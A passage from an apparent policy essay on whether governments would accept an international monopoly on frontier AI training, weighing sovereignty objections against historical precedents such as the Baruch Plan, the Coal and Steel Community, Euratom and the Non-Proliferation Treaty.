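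### Would the same governments reject a monopoly?

The UN debates concerned discussions, standards and incident reports, so none of the governments was saying whether it would accept an international monopoly on frontier AI. A government might resist a small transfer of authority but accept a larger one on better terms.

The American statements apply most clearly to MIRI's draft, which would give China a veto over training runs in the United States. An administration that refuses voluntary talks for fear of Chinese influence would hardly accept that. The statements apply less clearly to Forethought's Intelsat for AGI, which would start without China and give Washington 52% of the votes. Kratsios said in New Delhi that America wanted to lead an international AI ecosystem, and Intelsat for AGI would let it do so. But American companies would need an international organisation's approval for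 their largest training runs, which is "centralized control" in the ordinary sense.

China's support for UN oversight is poor evidence that it would support a monopoly. Intelsat for AGI, with nine founders drawn from America's allies and suppliers, closely resembles the clique that Fu condemned. MIRI's draft would suit China's interests as a great power much better, since nobody could outvote it. But China would then have to explain to the members of WAICO why only two countries had a seat on the Executive Council.

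The middle powers' joint statement supports the verification part of a monopoly but leaves out the ban. Macron's plan resembles the shared laboratory that a monopoly would run, but it rules out exclusivity because every region is supposed to have its own models. The Dutch government may be the easiest to persuade. It joined Pax Silica in June and signed the joint statement in September, so it seems comfortable with both American leadership and an international institution.

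### Ball's objection: who would police the limits?

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) holds that each country has the right to choose how it uses AI, within very wide bounds set only by "truly catastrophic or existential harms". Ball, an American policy analyst who later helped to draft the AI Action Plan, doubts that anyone could police even those bounds without global surveillance of all uses of AI, a problem that none of the speeches addressed.

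The argument concerns both authority and control. An unenforceable treaty on how India may use AI would still violate the right Ball describes. Surveillance would be objectionable even if India kept that right, because someone else could see what its hospitals, banks and army were doing. But Ball concedes more than Kratsios. If catastrophic harms do set a limit, a state has no right to cause them, and the dispute is over how likely frontier training is to cause one and what it would take to prevent it.

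Supporters of a monopoly can answer that it would restrict the training of AI models, not their use. A frontier training run needs a very large cluster of chips, and inspectors can watch a few hundred data centres without reading people's chatbot messages. This answer holds as long as dangerous models are expensive to train.

Ball expects any given AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. Grok 4 cost $480 million to train, so at that rate an equally capable model would cost about $480,000 after three years. Sixteen H100 chips, the cluster size at which MIRI's inspections begin, cost roughly that much in 2025. The monopoly would then have to monitor university laboratories, and a few years later perhaps private homes. Even if costs fell more slowly, monitoring would have to extend to smaller clusters every year.

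He finds a precedent in American export controls. They began in 2022 with a narrow range of chips for China. Smugglers and foreign data centres offered ways around them, and by January 2025 the US government had written rules for large chip clusters and advanced models worldwide. Trump repealed those rules, and Kratsios, speaking in New Delhi, described the repeal as a favour to India. The example shows that a small restriction can grow, but also that a government can drop the larger version without the world having become a surveillance state.

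On-chip monitoring would not satisfy Ball either. He calls it at best a compulsory security vulnerability, and at worst a way for governments to spy on everything the chips compute. He cites reports that Chinese hackers got into American phone companies' networks partly through the access those companies had to build in for police wiretaps.

Ball would focus on domestic rules instead. Private bodies licensed by government would certify AI developers who volunteered, and certification would protect them from most lawsuits over what their customers did with the models. Other countries could copy the system or recognise the same certifiers. Every state would keep its current authority. A developer could still refuse certification and train anyway, but it would be exposed to those lawsuits.

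### How supporters of limits reply

Many supporters of international action answer that states are defending control they do not have. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). If that is true, a government that refuses to cooperate keeps its right to decide but cannot protect its people from a model trained elsewhere. This is a strong reply to objections about control, but a government that cares about the right itself can still object, just as a country may refuse to let a better-run neighbour govern it.

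Another reply is to keep the shared rules narrow. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for testing and verifying what frontier models can do. A government would give up authority only over acts it does not want to commit. It might still object to the verification, for the reasons Ball gives.

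A third group would rely on national laws instead of an international authority. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, responded to the UN meetings in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) with a list of laws for every country to pass. He wants governments to license AI systems before development and again before release, halt work on AI that improves itself, and bar from their markets any company that fails basic safety requirements.

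Kratsios could not call this a sacrifice of self-determination, because each parliament would make its own decision. But it would give most states little control over frontier training. If Malawi closed its market to an American developer, the developer would barely notice and would keep training in the United States. The European Union could do more, since companies want its customers. But most frontier training would carry on as before unless the United States and China passed similar laws, and in September 2026 the American president was promising the opposite.

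António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, compared AI with nuclear weapons and recalled that Cold War rivals had seen the need to manage a shared danger to their existence. The comparison is a better argument for agreed limits than for a monopoly. The United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missiles and reduced their own, but neither handed its missiles to an international organisation.

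Some people who want international rules might still oppose a monopoly because it would concentrate power. Bengio listed concentration of power among the three main threats from AI, and Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI urged the Security Council to keep the power of AI from concentrating in one company or country. An organisation with nine governments on its board would not be a single company or country, but it would hold more of that power than any company or country does now.

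### The objections sorted

In the table, a "redesign" is a change that keeps the monopoly. National licensing would meet several of these objections, but it does not count as a redesign because it would end the monopoly.

| Objection | Kind of sovereignty | Authority or control? | Could a redesign meet it? | Who presses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders would decide what we may train | Westphalian | Authority | Only for states given a veto | United States |
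| A rival would gain influence over the body | Westphalian | Authority | Yes, by excluding the rival, which would then be free to train | United States, about China |
| A few powerful states would write the rules | International legal (equality) | Authority | Yes, with more seats and votes, if the powerful agree | China and many developing countries |
| We could not choose our own technology | Domestic and interdependence | Both | Barely, since there would be one frontier developer | China |
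| A foreign supplier could cut us off | Domestic and interdependence | Control | Partly, with guaranteed service and copies of the models in several countries | France |
| We lack the chips and skills to benefit | Domestic | Control | Yes, with money, training and a share of the chips | Developing countries |
| Enforcement would need global surveillance | Westphalian and domestic | Both | Yes while dangerous training needs large clusters, less so afterwards | Ball |
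| Central power over AI could become tyrannical | All four | Mainly control | Partly, with split keys and shutdown switches | Kratsios |
| Limits would slow growth and innovation | None | Neither | Partly, with a higher threshold | United States |

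## How often have states traded one kind of sovereignty for another?

The United States, China and India all want to keep their authority over AI, but all three belong to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), where no state can veto policy, the budget or amendments to the founding treaty. States often give up some authority in this way, but rarely much. The Measure of International Authority (MIA) dataset scores 76 international organisations on delegation, which means giving decisions to an international agent such as a secretariat or court, and on pooling, which means making joint decisions on which a state can be outvoted. Both scores run from 0, where governments keep full control, to 1. The average is 0.19 for delegation and 0.29 for pooling.

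### How the scores work

Version 4, the current release, has yearly scores from 1950 to 2019 (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, *International authority*). *From Scoring to Aggregation*, a 2017 book chapter by the same team, explains the method and reports results up to 2010. The researchers worked from treaties, statutes and rules of procedure, so the scores record formal authority. They looked at six kinds of decision: admitting members, suspending them, amending the constitution, setting the budget, dealing with members that don't pay, and making policy.

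The delegation score averages three measures over the six kinds of decision: who proposes the decision, who takes part in making it final, and how strong the organisation's courts are. A body scores 0 if governments instruct everyone in it, while a secretariat scores 1 if, for example, its staff must swear not to take orders from any state.

The pooling score starts from the voting rule. A decision that each state makes for itself scores 0, unanimity 0.33, a supermajority 0.66 and a simple majority 1. The researchers then reduce the score if the result is not fully binding or if states have to ratify it. For example, a binding two-thirds vote on policy scores 0.66. If every member has to ratify the result, the score falls to a quarter of that, about 0.17, because each state can again veto the decision.

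| Kind of decision | Average delegation, 1950–2010 | Average pooling, 1950–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the budget | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Making policy | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Admitting members | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Dealing with members that don't pay | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Amending the constitution | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Suspending a member | 0.11 | 0.14 |

States share the most control over budgets and the least over suspensions and constitutional change, where the loss of sovereignty is easiest to see. They also rarely let secretariats make final decisions. Hooghe and colleagues found only two that had ever done so: the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, from 1952 to 1967, and the Commonwealth's secretariat, which since 2004 has decided what to do about members that don't pay. The emergency power that MIRI's draft gives the head of its technical body over training thresholds would therefore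 be very unusual.

International organisations have gained authority over time. Among the 51 that existed continuously from 1975 to 2010, average delegation rose from 0.16 to 0.24 and average pooling from 0.29 to 0.35, mostly after 1992. The rise in pooling is roughly equivalent to each organisation replacing unanimity with a supermajority for two of its six kinds of final decision. Over the whole period from 1950, pooling rose in 37 of the 76 organisations, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 27.

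The highest score in any year was 0.65 for delegation and 0.73 for pooling. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation and the commission that regulates shipping on the Rhine scored zero for delegation in every year. ICAO and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, pool the most, and neither lets a single state block any of the six kinds of decision. But ICAO's members can opt out of its technical standards by notifying the organisation, which makes losing a vote easier to accept.

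These scores would be a poor guide to the AI treaties, because they don't record who holds the votes. Forethought's Intelsat for AGI would get the top score of 1 for its simple-majority decisions, even though the United States could make them alone. MIRI's two-member council would score 0.33 for deciding by consensus, the same as an organisation in which every member has a veto, even though the smaller parties to MIRI's treaty would have no vote.

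Both treaties would also concentrate authority more than usual. Jetschke and Standaert, in *When international organisations grow, power spreads*, studied 98 regional organisations between 1945 and 2016. As these organisations gained powers, they spread them over more organs, and none with a broad remit kept its powers in one organ or a small group. Jetschke and Standaert think this happened mainly because complicated work needs specialised bodies, not because governments wanted to protect their sovereignty. Intelsat for AGI would leave nearly everything to one board. MIRI's draft has two main organs, but the same two governments would have a veto in both.

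### What the pattern predicts for an AI monopoly

The number of members an organisation has and the range of policy fields it covers help to predict its delegation and pooling scores. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, compared 72 organisations on both features as they stood in 2010, using a list of 25 policy fields. Organisations with more members delegate more and pool more, since nearly 200 vetoes would paralyse a global body. Organisations that cover more fields also delegate more, because they need a secretariat to manage the complexity. But they pool less, because governments keep their vetoes when they can't foresee which decisions will anger their own voters.

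The number of members affects pooling much more than the number of fields does. An organisation with three to six members typically requires unanimity for every decision, while a global one does not require it for at least two or three of the six kinds of decision. The numbers of members and fields, together with a few other features such as weighted voting, account for about 65% of the variation in pooling but only 24% of the variation in delegation.

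An AI monopoly would have few voting members, two in MIRI's draft and nine founders in Forethought's, so the pattern predicts that they would insist on vetoes. Its scope is harder to classify. Training AI models is formally one task, and organisations with narrow tasks pool more authority. But if the models come to run hospitals, tax offices and armies, a vote about them would affect nearly every ministry, and Hooghe and Marks think governments keep their vetoes when decisions affect so many areas.

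The prediction for delegation is less clear, because a broad technology suggests a strong secretariat, while a small membership and one dominant state both suggest a weak one. MIRI's draft fits the prediction about vetoes, but Intelsat for AGI does not, because eight of its nine proposed founding members could be outvoted on any ordinary decision.

The IMF and the World Bank also decide by weighted majority. In Hooghe and Marks's study, which scores only final decisions, they pool more authority than any other organisation. Hooghe and Marks point out that lending decisions mainly affect borrowers, not the countries that hold most of the votes. The same reasoning suggests that Forethought's founders would readily accept majority votes on whether India is in good standing, but would want a veto over which models their own hospitals may use.

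The intergovernmental organisation for international rail carriage was fairly small, with 47 members in 2010, but it pooled far more sovereignty than the pattern predicts. It took most decisions by simple majority. Trains have to meet common standards to cross borders, and a country gives up little by accepting them. A common ban on dangerous training runs might be just as valuable, but a state would give up much more by accepting it.

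### What borrowers gave up for credit

The scores measure how much authority states gave up but not what they received in return. Krasner's history of lending to governments is better evidence of what they received. In each of its cases, states gave up some Westphalian sovereignty (freedom from outside authority) and received something that helped them govern.

| State | Authority given up | What it received |
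|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Empire, 1881 | Collection of several taxes | Cancellation of much of its debt |
| Serbia, 1895 | Sole control of revenue from state monopolies and some taxes | A consolidation of its loans |
| Greece, after 1897 | Control of customs and monopoly revenues | New loans and the end of an occupation |
| IMF borrowers | Some control of taxes, spending and staffing | Foreign currency in a crisis |
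| European Union members | The last word on market rules and, in the euro area, interest rates | A vote on the rules and rates that affect them |

No court can make a sovereign state repay its debts, and lenders can seize little if it doesn't. Renaissance bankers charged high interest and accepted that kings would sometimes default, which left the kings' autonomy intact. A government that let its creditors supervise its revenues could make a more believable promise to repay, and so borrow at lower interest. Similarly, a state that promised not to train large AI models would let inspectors in so that others could believe it.

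Greece first offered its creditors weaker assurances. In 1832 it borrowed 60 million francs under a treaty with Britain, France and Russia, promising to pay the interest from its treasury's receipts before anything else, but it later defaulted. For new loans after 1878 it set aside particular revenues, including those from its monopolies on matches and playing cards. In 1897 it lost a war with Turkey over Crete and could pay neither its creditors nor the indemnity that Turkey demanded.

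Germany and France pressed for a foreign commission to control the revenues, and Greece accepted when it became clear that nobody would lend otherwise. Turkish troops left the Greek region of Thessaly in 1898, after Greece had arranged a loan for the indemnity. One member of the Greek parliament said that the commission suspended the country's independence. In Krasner's terms, the commission suspended much of Greece's Westphalian sovereignty, but Greece remained a recognised state and regained control of Thessaly.

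The Ottoman Empire's creditors collected its salt, tobacco, stamp, spirit and fishing taxes through their own large administration. Serbia got milder terms. Its monopolies commission had four Serbian members and two bondholder representatives, one German and one French, so the foreigners could watch everything the commission did but could not outvote the Serbians.

The IMF made outside supervision routine. When governments designed the fund in the 1940s, European countries expected to borrow from it and did not want it to supervise them. The United States, which expected to lend, wanted it to have that power and blocked nearly all its operations for several years, until the directors gave way in 1950. Since then, loan conditions have covered matters as domestic as the number of government employees, food subsidies and the tax on beer, and the international lenders have sometimes placed their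 own staff in important government offices.

These bargains can be temporary. Britain borrowed $3.9 billion from the IMF in 1976, cut public spending to meet the conditions and had repaid the money by 1979. After that, the fund had no more say over the British budget than it had before the loan. A state in an AI monopoly would have no comparable debt to repay, so outside supervision would last as long as others feared that the state might train a large model.

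### The European Union's exchange

Members of the European Union made a larger and more permanent exchange. Before the Single European Act of 1986 extended majority voting, Margaret Thatcher had officials study what Britain might lose. According to Hooghe and Marks, the officials concluded that Britain had most to fear in social and environmental policy. But they advised accepting more majority voting because other countries' vetoes on opening up markets were the greater danger, and Britain gave up its own veto on those questions to remove everyone else's.

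France had resisted the same exchange in 1965. Charles de Gaulle brought the Community to a standstill because he feared majority voting would leave France isolated over the agricultural policy that paid French farmers. Even where members accept majority voting, they often avoid using it. Hooghe and Marks cite the political scientist Mareike Kleine, who found that EU governments frequently soften a decision that would cause one of them serious trouble at home.

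Monetary policy is the clearest case of states giving up authority to gain control. In the early 1990s, France had the right to set its own interest rates, but it wanted to keep the franc stable against the German mark, so in practice it had to follow the rates that the German central bank set for Germany. When France adopted the euro, it gave up that right and gained a vote on a common rate. A country that depends entirely on American AI might likewise see a vote in an international monopoly as a gain in control.

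Greece also gave up its own currency, and later needed it. In 2010 it could no longer borrow at interest rates it could afford, and it had no currency of its own to devalue. It accepted €110 billion in loans from the other euro countries and the IMF, on terms that covered pensions, taxes and public-sector pay. In July 2015, Greek voters rejected the lenders' latest terms by 61% to 39%. The government accepted similar terms eight days later, because its banks were closed and it would otherwise probably have had to leave the euro. Greece still had the authority to refuse the loans, but it had lost most of its ability to manage without them.

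### How often states take authority back

Governments seldom leave international organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022 in a dataset of 534 organisations, or three to four a year. About half of the countries that left eventually rejoined, so fewer than two withdrawals a year have lasted. By some calculations, governments carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave.

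The withdrawals involved 127 countries and 90 organisations. Good Authority's *good to know exiting an international organization* gives these figures, updates the record to 2026 and finds no escalation over the past 10 to 15 years. The United States announced in January 2026 that it would leave 66 international bodies, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that only a handful of these are among the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations it belongs to. It is staying in the United Nations, where it has a veto, and in the World Bank, where it has the most votes. On that record, the United States would be more likely to stay in Intelsat for AGI than in an organisation that could outvote it.

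UNESCO is the opposite case. The United States announced in 1983 that it was leaving, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. Its third departure takes effect on 31 December 2026. Britain left in 1985, after most members rejected its proposals for reform.

Researchers disagree about whether giving an international organisation more authority makes states more likely to leave it. Lenz (2017) warned that the growing authority of international organisations might fuel a political backlash. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations*, examined more than 160,000 combinations of a state, an organisation and a year, and found 188 withdrawals. Other things being equal, states were more than twice as likely to leave organisations that could bind them by majority vote. The effect was strongest for democracies,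 whose governments answer to voters even for decisions they could not block.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested for a link between authority and withdrawal in several ways and found none. The studies measure authority differently, and with so few withdrawals the result may depend on the measure used. Even if Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild are right, withdrawal remains rare. Their 188 cases mean that about one membership in 860 ends in withdrawal each year, and twice that rate would be one in 430.

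Which state leaves matters more for an AI monopoly. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) found that organisations usually survive a withdrawal but are more likely to collapse when founding members leave. All nine governments with guaranteed votes in Intelsat for AGI would be founders. The study also found that organisations tend to survive the departure of an economically powerful member, often because they reform or the member returns. I doubt Intelsat for AGI would survive the departure of the United States in this way, because it would lose half its computing power and immediately face a rival.

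States that are losing power are also more likely to leave, because their threats will be less effective later. In an AI monopoly, a member that saw its advantage in chips or engineers shrinking might therefore try to renegotiate early.

### What Britain got back

Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, after supporters of Brexit promised to "take back control", and left in 2020. It first recovered authority. Parliament can now change nearly all the laws that came from the EU, ministers can negotiate trade agreements, and EU citizens no longer have a right to settle in the country. The main exception is Northern Ireland, which still follows many EU rules on goods, and the EU's court has the final say on what those rules mean.

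Control over the border changed less predictably. Net migration rose to more than 900,000 in the year to March 2023, roughly three times its level at the time of the referendum. Most of the newcomers came from outside the EU on British visas, which the government could also have refused as an EU member. When ministers tightened the rules, the numbers fell sharply. Britain therefore already had a good deal of control over legal migration before Brexit, and leaving extended that control to people from the EU.

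Britain had much less control over people who arrived without permission. About 300 people crossed the Channel in small boats in 2018 and more than 45,000 in 2022. When Britain left the EU, it lost access to the system for returning asylum seekers to the first member state they had reached. Britain had returned few people that way, and smugglers had other reasons to switch from lorries to boats, so Brexit probably explains only a small part of the increase. But leaving gave Britain no new power to make France take anyone back.

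Britain also found some of its new authority too expensive to use. It postponed border checks on food from the EU five times, and physical checks began only in April 2024. In May 2025 it agreed in outline to follow EU food and farming rules again, including future changes, in return for easier trade. It would be able to comment on those changes but not vote on them. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's official forecaster, assumes that Brexit will leave productivity 4% lower in the long run than if Britain had stayed in the EU.

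Other Europeans seem to have taken this as a warning. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that the referendum and the long negotiations that followed increased public support for integration in the remaining member states.

Britain was also unusually well placed to leave. It had its own currency, a large economy and officials who could take over most of the EU's work, whereas most members of an AI monopoly would have neither a frontier model nor the chips to train one.

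### What the record leaves out

All these counts cover only bargains that governments accepted. MIA scores existing organisations with a permanent staff, so proposals that governments rejected have no score. Norwegian voters refused to join the European Community in 1972 and the European Union in 1994. Norway still adopts most of the EU's market rules through a separate agreement that gives it market access but no vote on the rules. The withdrawal figures omit these refusals, and MIA counts the separate agreement as one more organisation. If refusals outnumber agreements, the record greatly overstates how willing states are to make such exchanges.

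It also provides little evidence of how free the states were. Greece had lost a war in 1897, and the Ottoman Empire was close to defaulting. Whether such bargains were contracts or coercion depends on the baseline, as with the Peace of Westphalia, and a dataset of voting rules cannot settle that. The strongest states appear in this history mostly as lenders, so it is better evidence of what Malawi might accept than of what the United States or China would.

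The best-documented exchanges concern trade and money, where a bad bargain makes a government poorer but seldom puts it in danger of invasion. States have been much more careful about security. NATO decides by consensus, and Hooghe and Marks give it a pooling score of zero. The Economic Community of West African States is a partial exception. Its members keep their vetoes in every field except peacekeeping, where a council of member states can send troops by a two-thirds vote, though that vote does not require any member to give up its own weapons.

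## What happened when states tried to pool strategic technologies?

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, which it had first used less than a year earlier. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage all nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Governments later agreed to joint control of coal and steel, nuclear fuel, and communications satellites. They also agreed to a treaty that let five states keep nuclear weapons while its other members gave up the right to acquire them.

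### The Baruch Plan

The American proposal began as a March 1946 report for the State Department by a group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced on the website Atomic Archive, rejects both a simple promise not to use the bomb and a ban that relies on inspectors. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make explosive for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge what its owner intended.

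The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that alone could mine uranium and thorium, turn them into bomb material and study atomic explosives. Anyone else who did these things would be breaking the rules, whatever their purpose, because "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". A ban on large training runs has the same advantage, because an inspector only has to find the run, not work out what the model is for.

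States could continue work judged safe under licence, such as running research reactors and power stations that burned "denatured" fuel, which supposedly nobody could turn into a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that fuel cannot be denatured in this way, although experts at the time believed it could. The line between safe and dangerous work was therefore in the wrong place. A training threshold for AI could similarly be set too high, leaving dangerous models below it.

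The authority would have had no army, and the Acheson-Lilienthal report concedes that it could not defend a plant against the country around it. The authority would have spread its plants and stockpiles across many countries. If one country seized those on its soil, the others would have similar ones, and the country that seized them would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. Forethought's plan to put half of its AI project's computing power outside the United States follows the same logic but would give other countries much less warning, because a government that seized a data centre with a working model inside could use the model the same day.

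Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, left more of the mining to private companies. He also added a demand, in the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto penalties for building bombs. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

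Every state would have lost the right to mine uranium or make bomb material, and the five permanent members would also have lost a veto. In return, each state would have gained some protection from the others' bombs.

### The Soviet reply

On 30 December 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based on the plan. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a newspaper dispatch written that day (Kihss, 1946). The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, explained his government's objections at length in the Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (UN Security Council, 1948).

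His objection to losing the veto was about authority. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no practical value, because the only real sanction against a great power that built bombs would have been war, and a Security Council vote could neither start nor prevent one. That is less true of a great power's allies, since a small country that broke the rules would have had good reason to want a Soviet veto protecting it.

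Gromyko also refused to put any branch of the Soviet economy under foreign control. Again, he objected mainly to outside authority rather than to the presence of foreigners on Soviet soil. In June 1947 his government had proposed an international commission that could visit mines and nuclear plants, check their stocks and investigate suspected violations. According to Kihss, he also accepted that such inspectors could decide some matters by majority vote. But he would not let an outside body own or run the plants, or decide who could build one.

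He expected the United States to dominate that body, and he had grounds to, because Soviet delegates regularly lost votes at the UN in those years. Giving Soviet allies more votes might have eased the problem, but the Americans would then have had the same complaint.

The main objection about control concerned timing. The American plan began with a survey of the world's uranium and thorium, and set no date for inspecting the plants that made bomb material. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its mines while the United States still had its bombs, factories and most of its secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have stopped halfway and lost little. The Soviet counter-proposal had the opposite fault, because it required every state to destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and only the United States had any.

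A better timetable might not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the Americans had given up hope of agreement, and both they and the Soviets were negotiating for propaganda. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence about how two governments that wanted a deal would behave.

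The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The UN commission closed in 1952, and in 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants but does not own them.

It would be harder to win support for a similar plan for AI than it was for atomic energy in 1946. Governments ran all nuclear work then, and nobody was making money from atomic power, whereas an AI monopoly would take a profitable business from private companies. People had also seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No AI system has done comparable damage, so a government would have to ask for large sacrifices based on a forecast.

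### Coal and steel

France had more success pooling coal and steel, an older war industry. On 9 May 1950 its foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that France and West Germany place their coal and steel under a joint High Authority. This would make war between them "materially impossible", according to the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950* (1950). In 1951 the two countries signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community, along with Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

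The member states gave up a good deal of authority. The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (CVCE, 1951) barred them from subsidising their coal and steel companies or charging tariffs on each other's products. The High Authority's nine members decided by majority, and their decisions bound both governments and companies. No more than two members could come from one country, and none could take instructions from a government.

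No state could veto an ordinary decision. After the first six years, a government could veto appointments to the High Authority, but if it had already rejected two candidates for a single vacancy, another government could ask the Community's court to cancel any further veto as an abuse. None of the AI treaties has a court that could cancel repeated vetoes. Under MIRI's draft, for instance, the United States or China could block the same decision indefinitely.

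West Germany gave up less sovereignty than it seemed to when it joined the European Coal and Steel Community, because the Allies still limited its steel production and an international body allocated the coal of the Ruhr, its main industrial region. Those controls ended as the Community took over, and West Germany had an equal say in the new rules. France gained reliable access to German coal and some influence over German steel.

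Britain, then the largest coal and steel producer in Western Europe, refused to join the European Coal and Steel Community because France wanted it to accept the High Authority in principle before talks began. Britain lost little at first because it had its own mines and mills. A state that refused to join an AI monopoly would have less freedom, because all three designs would either ban large training runs outside the project or use chip controls to prevent them.

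The High Authority never owned the mines or steelworks, and it had no troops to stop a government from seizing them. It needed the governments' consent to use its strongest powers. When unsold coal piled up in 1959, it asked for crisis powers to limit production and imports, and France and West Germany were among the governments that refused. The European Commission, which had absorbed the High Authority in 1967, did obtain consent in 1980 for binding quotas on steel production, which lasted until 1988.

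The treaty expired in 2002, after fifty years, and the European Union took over its remaining work. By then oil, gas and nuclear power had made coal much less important. France and Germany had not fought again, but the Community was only part of the reason, since American troops and a common fear of the Soviet Union also kept the peace. The same six governments had signed a treaty in 1952 to pool their armies, but the French parliament rejected it in 1954.

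The Community's members had mature industries of roughly comparable strength, and none had to hand over secrets to join. The founders of an AI monopoly would have to persuade the United States to share a lead that it still has, so the Community is a better model for cooperation among the middle powers than for an arrangement that includes the United States.

### Euratom: ownership without control

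In 1957 the six governments founded a second community, Euratom, for nuclear energy. Article 86 of its treaty (*Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, 2016) makes "special fissile materials", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the Community. Article 87 gives whoever lawfully holds the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to safeguards, health and safety rules, and a Community agency's right to buy it first.

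A Dutch power company can burn enriched uranium that legally belongs to Euratom. The company chooses when to run the reactor and keeps the income. The Netherlands has given up authority but very little control, because neither the state nor the company holds title to the fuel, yet the company still decides how to use it. No member can veto this arrangement, since it is part of the treaty, which can be changed only with every member's consent.

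Community ownership extends only to material under Euratom's safeguards, which do not cover material that a member has set aside for defence. France later built nuclear weapons with plutonium that Euratom neither owned nor inspected.

Euratom does have some control over civilian material through other parts of the treaty. For a serious breach of the safeguards, the European Commission can take material away from a company or place the company under outside administrators for up to four months. In 1990 it put a German fuel manufacturer under such administrators. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1971 that France had broken the treaty by bypassing the Community's purchasing agency. In practice, however, power companies still negotiate most of their own contracts and the agency signs them.

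Euratom still exists, but Britain left it in 2020. Under the withdrawal agreement, Euratom's title to fissile material in Britain passed to the companies that had the right to use it. Title was already separate from possession, so the transfer did not require moving any uranium.

An AI treaty could copy this arrangement by having an international body own every advanced chip, while companies and governments used the chips freely as long as they obeyed the training limit. A government that cared mainly about authority would dislike this, but one that feared losing its computing power might accept it. Ownership would also give the body a legal basis for reclaiming chips from anyone who broke the limit, though someone would still have to physically seize them.

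This ownership model suits AI weights much less well than uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium and check the total against records, and reactors use it up. A company can copy weights a thousand times without changing the original, so a body that owned them would not know how many copies existed or who was running them.

### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 takes the right to have nuclear weapons from most of its members and leaves it to five, but it does not pool the technology. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

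About 185 other members have promised not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to help one another with it. The five also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Perhaps most valuable, each member gains some assurance that its neighbours are not building bombs.

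Each of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can veto an amendment, so the other members could not outvote them and abolish their privilege. The only deadline favoured the states without nuclear weapons. The treaty was to last 25 years unless its members extended it, and in 1995 these states could have demanded faster disarmament as a condition of extending it. They agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for political promises, and so lost most of that bargaining power.

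The two superpowers failed to agree on the Baruch Plan but later supported the NPT. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, argue that this was because each superpower could destroy the other by the 1960s, so neither expected to win by racing ahead, and both gained from keeping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

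Zaidi and Dafoe suggest why this may take longer with AI. A country that can strike back after a surprise attack gains little from more nuclear weapons, but nobody has identified a point where better AI stops being useful, so the leader would always have a reason to keep improving its AI.

India took part in the talks but refused to sign the treaty. Its objection was partly about authority, because the treaty permanently divided states by whether they had tested a bomb before a certain date. It was also about control, because equal legal rights would not have eased India's fear of China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, early enough to count as a nuclear power under the treaty. India asked the nuclear powers for guarantees of protection but did not get any it trusted.

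India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and several weapons in 1998, then regained access to nuclear trade in 2008 without giving up its weapons. Refusing to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty was expensive, but India ended up with both nuclear weapons and imported fuel, a combination the treaty denies to most of its members. An AI monopoly would struggle to sustain a boycott against a country of India's size.

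North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, partly because Moscow made this a condition for supplying reactors. After inspectors found that its plutonium did not match its declarations, it announced in March 1993 that it would leave. It suspended the withdrawal one day before the three months' notice ran out. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two new reactors.

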